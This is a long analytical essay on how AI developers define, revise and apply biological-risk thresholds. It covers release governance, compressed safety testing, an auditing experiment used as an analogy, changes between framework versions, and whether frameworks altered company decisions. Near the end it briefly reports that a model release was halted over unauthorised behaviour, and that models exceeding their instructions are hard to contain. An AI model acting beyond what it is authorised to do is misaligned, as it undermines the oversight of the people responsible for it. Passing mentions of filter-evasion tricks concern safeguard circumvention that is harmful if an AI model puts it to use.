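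The Trust's five members will elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. They have no financial interest in the company, so they have the least reason of anyone in this structure to want a favourable test result. They can replace directors, but they do not vote on an ordinary release. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and describes it as a good governance body more than an AI safety body.

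Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" judges its safety case adequate. The framework mentions three internal councils that may review plans, but it does not name their members or specify who can overrule them. The council members work for a company that pays senior staff partly in Alphabet shares. Alphabet still earns most of its money from advertising, so it could survive a delayed model more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI could.

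At all three companies, people with a stake in the business make the final decision on an ordinary release. If anyone without a stake is involved, they check the decision after it has been made.

### Less time to test

The clearest evidence that commercial pressure affects testing is about the time allowed for it. Employees told the Washington Post in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week that May to meet a launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

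Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had just days to evaluate new models, instead of months as before (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 11 April 2025). Some testers had less than a week for o3. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, and one person who took part said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

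OpenAI had said it would fine-tune models to see how much they could help someone make a biological threat, but the newspaper found that it had done so only in a limited way, with an older and weaker model. Without such training, a test may not draw out everything a model can do, so the score may be too low.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. It said there was no agreed procedure for methods such as fine-tuning, but it was confident that its own methods were the best available. Four days later it published the current version of its Preparedness Framework, which also cites the faster pace of releases as a reason to rely on automated tests.

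This defence is fair for benchmarks, because a computer can mark a thousand answers overnight and another month would not change the score. It is weaker for expert probing, where people need time to follow up odd results, and it hardly applies to a laboratory trial that takes eight weeks. Shorter schedules therefore reduce the amount of evidence and shift it towards the tests that least resemble an attack.

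METR noted that it had tested o3 that spring in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. More recent schedules seem a little better. In 2026, SecureBio had three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was long enough to find the weakness in the early variant and test OpenAI's replacement. In three days, testers might have found the weakness but probably wouldn't have had time to test the replacement.

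These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances. They also concern OpenAI far more than its rivals. No one has shown that a rushed test led a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. But the accounts do show that launch dates limited the testing that was supposed to determine when a model could launch.

### When factories chose their auditors

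Inspection results can be badly wrong when the inspected company controls the inspector, as evidence from another industry shows. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random, instead of letting it choose, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors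 earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%, so at least 52% of factories passed despite exceeding the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing a safe number instead of measuring.

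Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, apparently because they could no longer count on a clean report. The researchers introduced the random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

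In one respect AI companies have a worse conflict of interest than the factories did, because they run many of the tests themselves and also decide what counts as a failure. Developers that hire outside testers usually choose and pay them as well. Some published results also resemble the Gujarat pattern of readings just below the limit. For example, OpenAI concluded in 2025 that o3 was close to its High threshold but just below it.

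The comparison with AI companies has limits. The Gujarat auditors faked a physical quantity that anyone with the right equipment could measure again. AI companies mostly have to judge ambiguous evidence, and the experiment doesn't measure how often they lie. Their judgement can be biased even if nobody lies, because staff can sincerely give more weight to a reassuring test or stop looking once they find one. AI companies also have famous names to protect, while a small auditor in Gujarat had little reputation to lose and customers who wanted only a favourable result. The companies have at times ruled against their own interests, as Anthropic did when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous.

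The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how large the bias is in AI, but a better guide to what might reduce it. The repeat measurements are especially useful because they gave auditors a reason to be accurate even when nobody was watching. To do the same for AI, someone outside the company would have to rerun a random sample of the biological tests on the version of the model without filters. In the United States this still requires the developer's consent, because the government has only asked companies to volunteer their strongest models for inspection.

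## Who sets the thresholds, and how have they moved?

For now, developers also decide which test results count as dangerous, a decision someone would have to make even if outsiders reran every test. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also write and revise their own frameworks.

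### The thresholds today

The table below compares the companies' current biological thresholds. OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. Google DeepMind's threshold comes from version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. Version 3.1 added an earlier warning level.

| Threshold | Whose ability | What kind of help | Compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain, and use, a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated | ASL-3 protections |
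| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts needed to create a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | The tools of 2021 | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
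| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working alone | Enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process itself | Not stated | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" in standard scenarios | A world without generative AI | Review of a safety case before general release |

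Google DeepMind has only one misuse threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and it concerns how well resourced the attackers are rather than how much they know. DeepMind therefore has no direct equivalent of CB-2 or Critical.

No company states how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", so two careful people could look at the same trial and disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold. Estimates of that help so far include 1.42 times from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and 2.5 times from Anthropic's virology trial, while Anthropic once put its level of concern at five times. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that 1.42 does not worry him much, because AI will speed up nearly all mental work. He would worry about an increase closer to tenfold, or about people becoming able to do things they could not do before.

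*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out another ambiguity in OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI does not specify whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. If a million people have the basic training, a model would reach the threshold by enabling 100 of them under the first reading, but would have to enable all million under the second. A cautious company would choose the first reading, but OpenAI's rules allow either. The post also says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards worked.

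Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is the most specific of the five. In footnotes, the company describes the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the pool of experts as perhaps hundreds of people worldwide. But "functionally substitute" leaves room for judgement. A model might match a leading specialist on nine questions out of ten and give a confident wrong answer to the tenth. It might be a good substitute if the team could spot the error, but otherwise the team might still need the specialist.

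### How OpenAI's thresholds changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades. It now grades what the model can do and judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough.

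The 2023 rule already allowed OpenAI to release a very capable model if protections brought its risk down to medium, so letting the company release a High model is not a straightforward loosening. The bigger change is that OpenAI now has to show that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, instead of showing that they bring it down to medium. Medium risk had a written definition, and a critic could argue that a protected model did not meet it. A claim that safeguards are sufficient is harder to dispute, although OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened its requirements for what this means in practice.

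OpenAI also moved some abilities to a lower grade. In 2023, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. Since 2025, that ability has counted only if the threat is "highly dangerous", in which case the model is Critical. Under the 2023 version, a model was also Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat without further training. OpenAI would have had to stop developing such a model unless protections reduced the risk. The 2025 version has no separate grade for models that could guide a complete beginner, so one would probably be High, and OpenAI could release it with adequate safeguards.

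There is a reasonable argument for this change. A filter that can stop a biology student from getting dangerous help can probably also stop someone without any training, so the two cases may need much the same protection. The argument fails if an attacker steals the weights, because the filters are then useless and the number of people the model could help matters a great deal.

The same update added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risk has changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

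These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply copying a reckless competitor, but the weakest developer can still influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 70% and still be more protective, though it would have to argue that this added little danger because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. That might be true of the first company to lower its standards, but if several companies reason this way, attackers can choose from several poorly protected models, and fixing any one of them achieves little.

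A rival could also trigger the clause by releasing a strong open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can cheaply remove its safeguards.

When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### How Google DeepMind's threshold changed

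Google DeepMind started with two biological thresholds in May 2024. A model reached the first if it significantly enabled a non-expert to develop a known biological threat, and the second if it significantly enabled an expert to develop a novel one. In February 2025, the company replaced both with a single CBRN threshold, which a model reached if it could significantly assist a poorly resourced attacker, substantially increasing the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

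Version 3.0, in September 2025, extended the threshold to attackers with medium resources. It also replaced "mass casualty event" with expected harm "at severe scale", and dropped "significantly". Read literally, the new wording could mean that a model crosses the threshold with any uplift, if the extra expected harm is severe. Whether the new version is stricter depends on how Google DeepMind estimates harm, and estimates of rare disasters vary widely.

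The tracked levels in version 3.1 make the framework stricter, because Google DeepMind now has to act before a model reaches the main threshold. But since February 2025 the company has also described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and has warned that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers do.

### Anthropic's versions, from 2023 to July 2026

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than the other two companies and keeps a public log of the changes. In the first version, from September 2023, a model needed ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. The board had to approve the evaluations in advance. Testers had to use 1% as much computing power for elicitation as had been used for training, and leave a sixfold safety margin between the models they tested and a dangerous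 one.

In October 2024, Version 2.0 replaced these rules with more general ones, which required testers to match the effort that real attackers might make. Anthropic said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that nobody could yet predict the right safety margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and requiring a precise figure that nobody can calculate gives false comfort. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company matched the effort of an imaginary attacker, as they could check whether it spent 1% of its computing power on something.

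In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before it built models at the level below. The company argued that dangerous abilities did not develop in neat levels, so it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2 lowered the ASL-3 security standard just before Anthropic first had to meet it. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic no longer had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated insiders or from any employee working for a foreign state. Its reasoning, which may be right, was that novices were more likely to gain access to an unprotected model through a widely shared trick for evading the filters than through theft, and that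 few employees could steal a model anyway.

Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company had committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

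A footnote in the second version of the policy already made an exception to the old pledge, allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. The company would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In 2026 Anthropic turned this exception into the general rule. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It also said this situation had not yet arisen.

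Three commitments about rivals replaced the pledge. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

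The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that have reached its threshold for automating AI research. If a model reached CB-2 but could not automate AI research, neither commitment would require a delay, however far ahead Anthropic was. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to do so. This is much weaker than a duty to pause, because nobody could accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment if it chose to continue.

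For biology, Version 3.4 also lacks the earlier rule about unproven cases, which put the burden on showing that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic must instead discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. In a Risk Report, "we do not believe it has crossed" is therefore not equivalent to "we have ruled it out".

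The later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave the Trust its powers over external review. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4, in July, revised the threshold for AI research and some of the rules on Risk Reports, but did not change the biological thresholds.

### The novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic has defined the threat from skilled teams in three ways since March 2025:

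| | March 2025 (version 2.1) | February 2026 (version 3.0) | May 2026 (version 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with recent PhDs |
| What help counts | Substantial uplift, including much faster work or far lower technical barriers | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
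| Damage | Not stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Expected response | ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to define | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | The same |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) still had the February wording in April, so the change came with version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May. In the log, Anthropic says only that the new version better tracks the threat the company has in mind. It explained more in July about its threshold for AI research, describing the problem with the old wording and giving an example of a case that should not count.

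The new wording is looser about the kind of help a model gives but stricter about the damage a weapon could do. In February, a model had to help with weapons far worse than COVID-19 to reach the threshold, but since May, help with a weapon comparable to COVID-19 has been enough. Saying only that Anthropic raised the threshold is therefore misleading, though the change in the kind of help probably matters more in practice.

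Anthropic applied the new wording in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company said its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

Under the March 2025 wording, that evidence would probably have been enough. Substantial uplift counted even if the model only made existing work much faster. The word "may" would also have counted against the company, because it still had to show that a model was unlikely to have reached the threshold.

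February's wording is a closer match than it first appears, because "significant uplift" to relevant threat actors means almost the same as "significantly help threat actors". Most readers would therefore conclude that the models had crossed the threshold or might have. Anthropic could have objected that "may" was not a finding that the models had crossed it, since the rule about unproven cases no longer existed. It could also have argued that the uplift did not extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

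Under May's wording, the same evidence does not meet the threshold. For example, a team of recent PhDs might lack the world-leading specialist they need to design a novel weapon. If a model halved the time they spent on routine analysis and reduced their mistakes, it would help them significantly without replacing the specialist.

This makes a model's weaknesses more important than they were. MCNAIR's review of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic based its CB-2 judgement mostly on the model's lack of strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. Those are good reasons to think that a model can't replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to think that it can't help one. Mowshowitz adds that a team may be stuck on a particular technical problem instead of on strategy, and a single useful answer could then make a large difference.

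Help that falls short of replacing a specialist can still increase the risk considerably. Anthropic's August report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, puts the chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or it escapes, at 5% to 20% per decade. The company's high estimate of the total is 1 in 50 per decade. That matches the upper end of each range if there are ten such actors:

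10 × 10% × 10% × 20% = 2%

Now suppose the real chance of success is 5% and a model doubles it to 10% by speeding up the work. The total risk would rise from 1% to 2% per decade, even if every team still had to recruit a specialist. Mowshowitz thinks some of Anthropic's figures are too low, particularly for accidental release. He also expects more groups to try if they believe they can succeed, so the risk might more than double.

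Anthropic may have gained little in practice by rewording the threshold, because three months earlier it had already replaced the expected response, ASL-4, with an extension of ASL-3. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic introduced protections against both known and novel weapons for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it judged that they had reached only CB-1. The company would hardly have done this if its main aim had been to avoid restricting its customers.

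Crossing the threshold would still have required Anthropic to announce that it had a model capable of helping to create novel weapons of mass death. The company would also have had to explain why it did not meet its own recommendation that such models have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers. The announcement might have influenced legislators and rivals even if the filters had stayed the same.

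### Better definitions or moving goalposts?

The strongest reason for the May revision is that almost any good model would eventually have met February's wording. A model that writes software, summarises papers and drafts a grant application in an hour "significantly" helps every scientist, including the rare one who wants to build a weapon. If a company treats all such models as dangerous, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, much like a saturated test. Anthropic instead based the revised threshold on the obstacle it thinks matters most, the shortage of people with the necessary expertise.

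The early thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist yet, and OpenAI called its own "speculative" at the time. People have probably learned something since 2023 that justifies a change. Mowshowitz accepts this, and points out that if companies could never loosen a rule, they would avoid writing strict ones.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is also partly right, because one company can't make the world safe by itself if others release equally capable models with weaker protections. But the argument is weaker for biological filters than for a pause in development, because a filter on Claude still stops people who would misuse Claude, whatever other companies do. Anthropic has also kept its promise to maintain ASL-3 regardless of its competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters, so a firm commitment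 had some effect even though not every rival had made the same one.

The case against revision starts from the purpose of a threshold, which was to decide in advance what a company would do if a model turned out to be dangerous, because people make worse decisions when a launch is close and a lot of money depends on it. A company that redefines the danger when a model approaches the threshold is again deciding at the last moment. Mowshowitz also thinks the new CB-2 wording focuses on only one route to a novel weapon. A model might make experts much faster, or let a team avoid the hardest step, without substituting for anyone.

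He no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous even without crossing one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far generally made good decisions about what to release. But treating thresholds this way leaves the public relying on the company's good sense, when a written threshold was supposed to be useful even to people who did not trust the company.

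The timing of a change is some evidence of the motive, but not enough to establish it. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview by 26 May 2026, and it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 two days later. In June it published the card for Mythos 5, whose rating it found much less clear than earlier ones. OpenAI published its current framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3 the next day. These dates look suspicious, but developers now release models so often that almost any revision would come shortly before a release.

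What the staff knew when they wrote the new wording matters more. If Anthropic drafted the May threshold before it saw any biological results for Mythos 5, it could not have been trying to exempt that model specifically, although it might have expected the next model to come close. If it drafted the threshold afterwards, outsiders would have much more reason to be suspicious. Anthropic could settle this by recording in its log when it began each revision and which results it had at the time.

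A company that wants to refine a threshold rather than escape it should also be willing to apply the old wording to existing models and the new wording only to later ones. Failing that, it could publish its judgement under both. Similarly, businesses that change their accounting methods restate earlier results so that investors can compare the years. In August, after finding a gap in its filters, Anthropic raised its February estimate of its models' risk from "very low" to "low", which shows that it can revise a past judgement in an unflattering direction. If it had judged Mythos 5 under both February's and May's wording, readers could have seen whether the new wording changed the outcome.

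OpenAI applied an old threshold to a new model in August 2026, though for cybersecurity rather than biology. It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities under its existing framework, which it said it had first published well before models came near that level. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept an inconvenient result instead of rewriting the definition. However, cyber tests produce clearer results than biological ones, because a model either breaks into a test system or does not. A company can reinterpret "substitute" in CB-2 without changing the wording of its policy.

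Developers might be less tempted to move a threshold if there were more of them. The LessWrong contributor suggests keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular obstacles to an attack. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are similar. With such levels, Anthropic could have said in August that its models had passed a warning level for significant uplift but not the final threshold, and the public would have known in advance what protections to expect at that level.

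## Have the frameworks changed what companies do?

Companies have acted on their biological thresholds several times since early 2025, however those thresholds were worded at the time. When a test result worried them, they usually added filters or limited who could use the model for biology. They rarely delayed a release, and no company has announced cancelling one for this reason.

| Date | Model and judgement | Protection | Effect on release | Did the company call it precautionary? |
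|---|---|---|---|---|
| February and April 2025 | OpenAI's deep research and o3: close to helping novices, but below High | No High safeguards | No known delay | Not applicable |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: below ASL-3 after extra tests | ASL-2 | Short delay for testing | Not applicable |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4: Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Filters, vetted exemptions and stronger security | No known delay | Yes |
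| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4: no need for ASL-3 | ASL-2 | No known delay | Not applicable |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent: OpenAI's first High rating in biology | Filters and account monitoring | No known delay | Yes |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: Google DeepMind's first early warning in biology | Filters, with few details | No known delay | In effect, since a warning comes before the threshold |
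| August 2025 | Grok 4: xAI said it might have dangerous abilities | Filters | No known delay | Not stated |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not | For Fable 5, a filter covering almost all of biology | Narrower release | Yes |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not | ASL-3 | No known delay | Not stated |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: High in biology, below Critical | Filters, with fuller access for approved organisations | No known delay on biological grounds | Not stated |

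When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it called the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg). "Provisional" suggests that the company might have removed the protections if better evidence had been reassuring. But in February 2026, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4, and it had applied ASL-3 to at least four later models.

### One launch, two decisions

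Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the same policy, but gave only Opus 4 the stronger protections. Comparing the two models therefore offers a rare chance to see whether test results affected the decision.

In the trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, participants with Opus 4 averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, plus or minus 11, and those with only the internet averaged 25%. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic puts the ASL-3 threshold for this trial at an uplift of 2.8 times, well below the fivefold figure that would have indicated significant additional risk. Neither model reached it:

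Opus 4: 63 ÷ 25 = 2.5 times

Sonnet 4: 42 ÷ 25 = 1.7 times

The decision makes more sense once the margins of error are included. At the upper end of each range, the figures would be:

Opus 4: (63 + 13) ÷ 25 = 3.0 times

Sonnet 4: (42 + 11) ÷ 25 = 2.1 times

Opus 4 could therefore have been above the threshold, while Sonnet 4 was probably below it. This calculation treats the internet-only average as exact, but Sonnet 4 would stay below 2.8 even if the true average were 20% (53 ÷ 20 = 2.65). Anthropic did not say it reasoned this way, and it also considered other evidence. For example, specialists from Deloitte thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, although it still made errors that would cause many attackers to fail. They saw much less change in Sonnet 4.

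Anthropic exempted the cheaper of the two models, which could look convenient, but the exemption did not last. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 both received ASL-3, and by February 2026 the only major recent model without it was Haiku 4.5, the smallest.

Anthropic had also simplified the decision by then. Any model with general abilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4 now gets ASL-3 without a new trial, and the company saves its expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3. This is a sensible use of a testing budget if the main aim is to decide which models can be exempted. But Anthropic learns less about how much uplift its strongest models give novices, because it did not repeat the weapons-planning trial for Opus 4.6.

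### Has biology ever stopped a release?

The clearest case of a delay over biological risk came in February 2025. Days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Dario Amodei that it might help people make biological weapons. Staff offered to work through the night to finish extra tests within 72 hours, according to a 2025 profile of Amodei in Bloomberg Businessweek. He told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer.

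Anthropic's staff tested the model for almost a week, with help from specialists at Gryphon Scientific, and concluded that it was less capable than they had feared. The company then released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful", because rivals were rushing out their own models and he was about to close an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

Amodei is the main source for this story, which is favorable to him. Still, he gave his staff more time when they had offered to manage with less, the opposite of what employees described at OpenAI. We can't tell from this episode whether Anthropic would have delayed the model's release for months if the result had been bad.

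Anthropic faced something closer to that choice in June 2026, when its filters for Claude Fable 5 could not yet separate dangerous biology from harmless biology precisely enough. Waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company instead released Fable with a filter that sent almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about blood tests, to a less capable model. This let people such as programmers and lawyers use Fable for their work immediately.

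Staff then rewrote the filter's rules, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the version announced on 7 August diverted about 85% fewer biology requests than the old one. That figure measures convenience rather than safety. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests, but it doesn't say how many the filter missed.

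Fable's filter still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says that people cannot yet use the ordinary version for professional biology research or drug development. The restriction also blocks useful work. In the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company does not offer that ability for general use in its most capable model. Life scientists can apply for access to models with looser filters through a verification programme.

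In 2026, companies stopped or postponed some models entirely, but they mostly gave reasons other than biological risk. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused some internal work on Astra in August because it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. In late September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) does not mention a biological reason.

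Anthropic then postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. No incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Biological risk may have played some part, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters, but Amodei did not single it out.

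Another pause might have been related to biological risk. Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) includes the passage but does not specify whether the filters concerned biology, hacking or both. If they included biology, this would be the first known case of a company holding back finished models partly because its biological safeguards were too weak.

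Biological risk has usually led companies to narrow releases rather than cancel them, because they can remove most of biology from a product and still sell the rest. Few customers need help with virology. A company cannot do the same with a model that exceeds its instructions, because the problem could appear in any task. Companies may therefore take biological risk seriously without having cancelled a release, but nobody has yet seen one give up a whole product over it.

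### Did the frameworks cause the protections?

The frameworks made a difference to these protections only if companies would have done less without them. No published study appears to have measured this. The available evidence comes from the timing of the decisions, comparisons between companies, and the companies' own explanations.

The strongest case that a framework changed what a company did is Anthropic's first use of ASL-3. In 2023 the company promised to have stronger protections ready before it released a model that needed them. In early 2025 it expected to have such a model soon and had already begun strengthening its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. When the tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive, the filters were ready. The written commitment may have mattered mainly as a deadline. Filters take months to build, so a company that starts only after a bad result has to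 choose between a long delay and an unprotected release.

Other explanations for that decision are weak. California had not yet passed its law, and the filters made the model more expensive to run and less useful to some customers. No rival had taken a comparable step, so Anthropic was not copying a competitor. Opus 4's average score in the planning trial was also below the numerical threshold, which Anthropic could have used as an excuse to do nothing.

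A framework may also help employees who want to slow down. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet case, staff could appeal to a level the company had already defined, instead of persuading Amodei from scratch that the danger deserved attention. Several prominent researchers who had joined Anthropic from OpenAI would also have noticed if Anthropic had moved away from its safety commitments, which some of them had criticised OpenAI for doing.

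OpenAI also credits its own framework, saying that it guided the company in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold in biology. About a month before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was adding. One would expect this order of events if the framework worked as intended, but the same events would have followed if OpenAI's leaders had simply been worried. A company would also naturally say that its policy had guided it.

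Sceptics can argue that cautious people wrote the frameworks and would have added the protections anyway. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, three years before Anthropic had a policy, because they wanted to build AI more responsibly. If their beliefs led to both the policy and the filters, the policy may have had little effect of its own.

Some decisions also went beyond what the frameworks required. Anthropic gave Fable 5 protections against novel weapons without concluding that the model had reached CB-2, and Amodei presented the pauses in launches as voluntary. When a company takes large steps that its rules do not require, its leaders' judgement must explain at least part of its behaviour. Anthropic's late change to its ASL-3 security standard also suggests this, because the company adjusted the rule to suit what it was ready to do.

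OpenAI's history only partly supports the idea that adopting a framework leads to more testing. Its testing periods became much shorter after it adopted one. Ho and Berg also found that the biology section of the system card for o3 and o4-mini appeared substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. But OpenAI's strongest biological safeguards, including the filters on ChatGPT agent, all came after it adopted the framework. The framework may have affected protections more than the amount of testing.

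Comparing companies shows a clearer pattern, but not whether the frameworks caused it. Of the eight developers that Ho and Berg examined in June 2025, the four with published biological tests all had frameworks. Among the other four, xAI had only a draft, and Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had none.

This pattern could arise because frameworks led companies to test, or because companies that already tested were more willing to write frameworks. Size matters too, since a large American developer can more easily pay for specialists. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models. They gain less by admitting that a model is dangerous, because they cannot filter its use once people run it on their own computers. Eight companies are too few to separate these explanations.

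xAI is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In August 2025 it finalised its framework, said that its best model might have dangerous biological abilities, and reported that it had added filters. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all announced similar protections in the previous three months, so xAI may have been following its rivals.

Four companies with differently worded thresholds all decided within about three months that their models might be dangerous. The models may have reached similar abilities at about the same time, or Anthropic's decision may have made it awkward for a rival with an equally capable model to claim that it was harmless. In either case, the exact wording of each threshold probably mattered less than the fact that companies had agreed to have one. Frameworks may have worked partly by giving competitors something to copy, an effect that would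 not show up in a comparison between companies with and without them.

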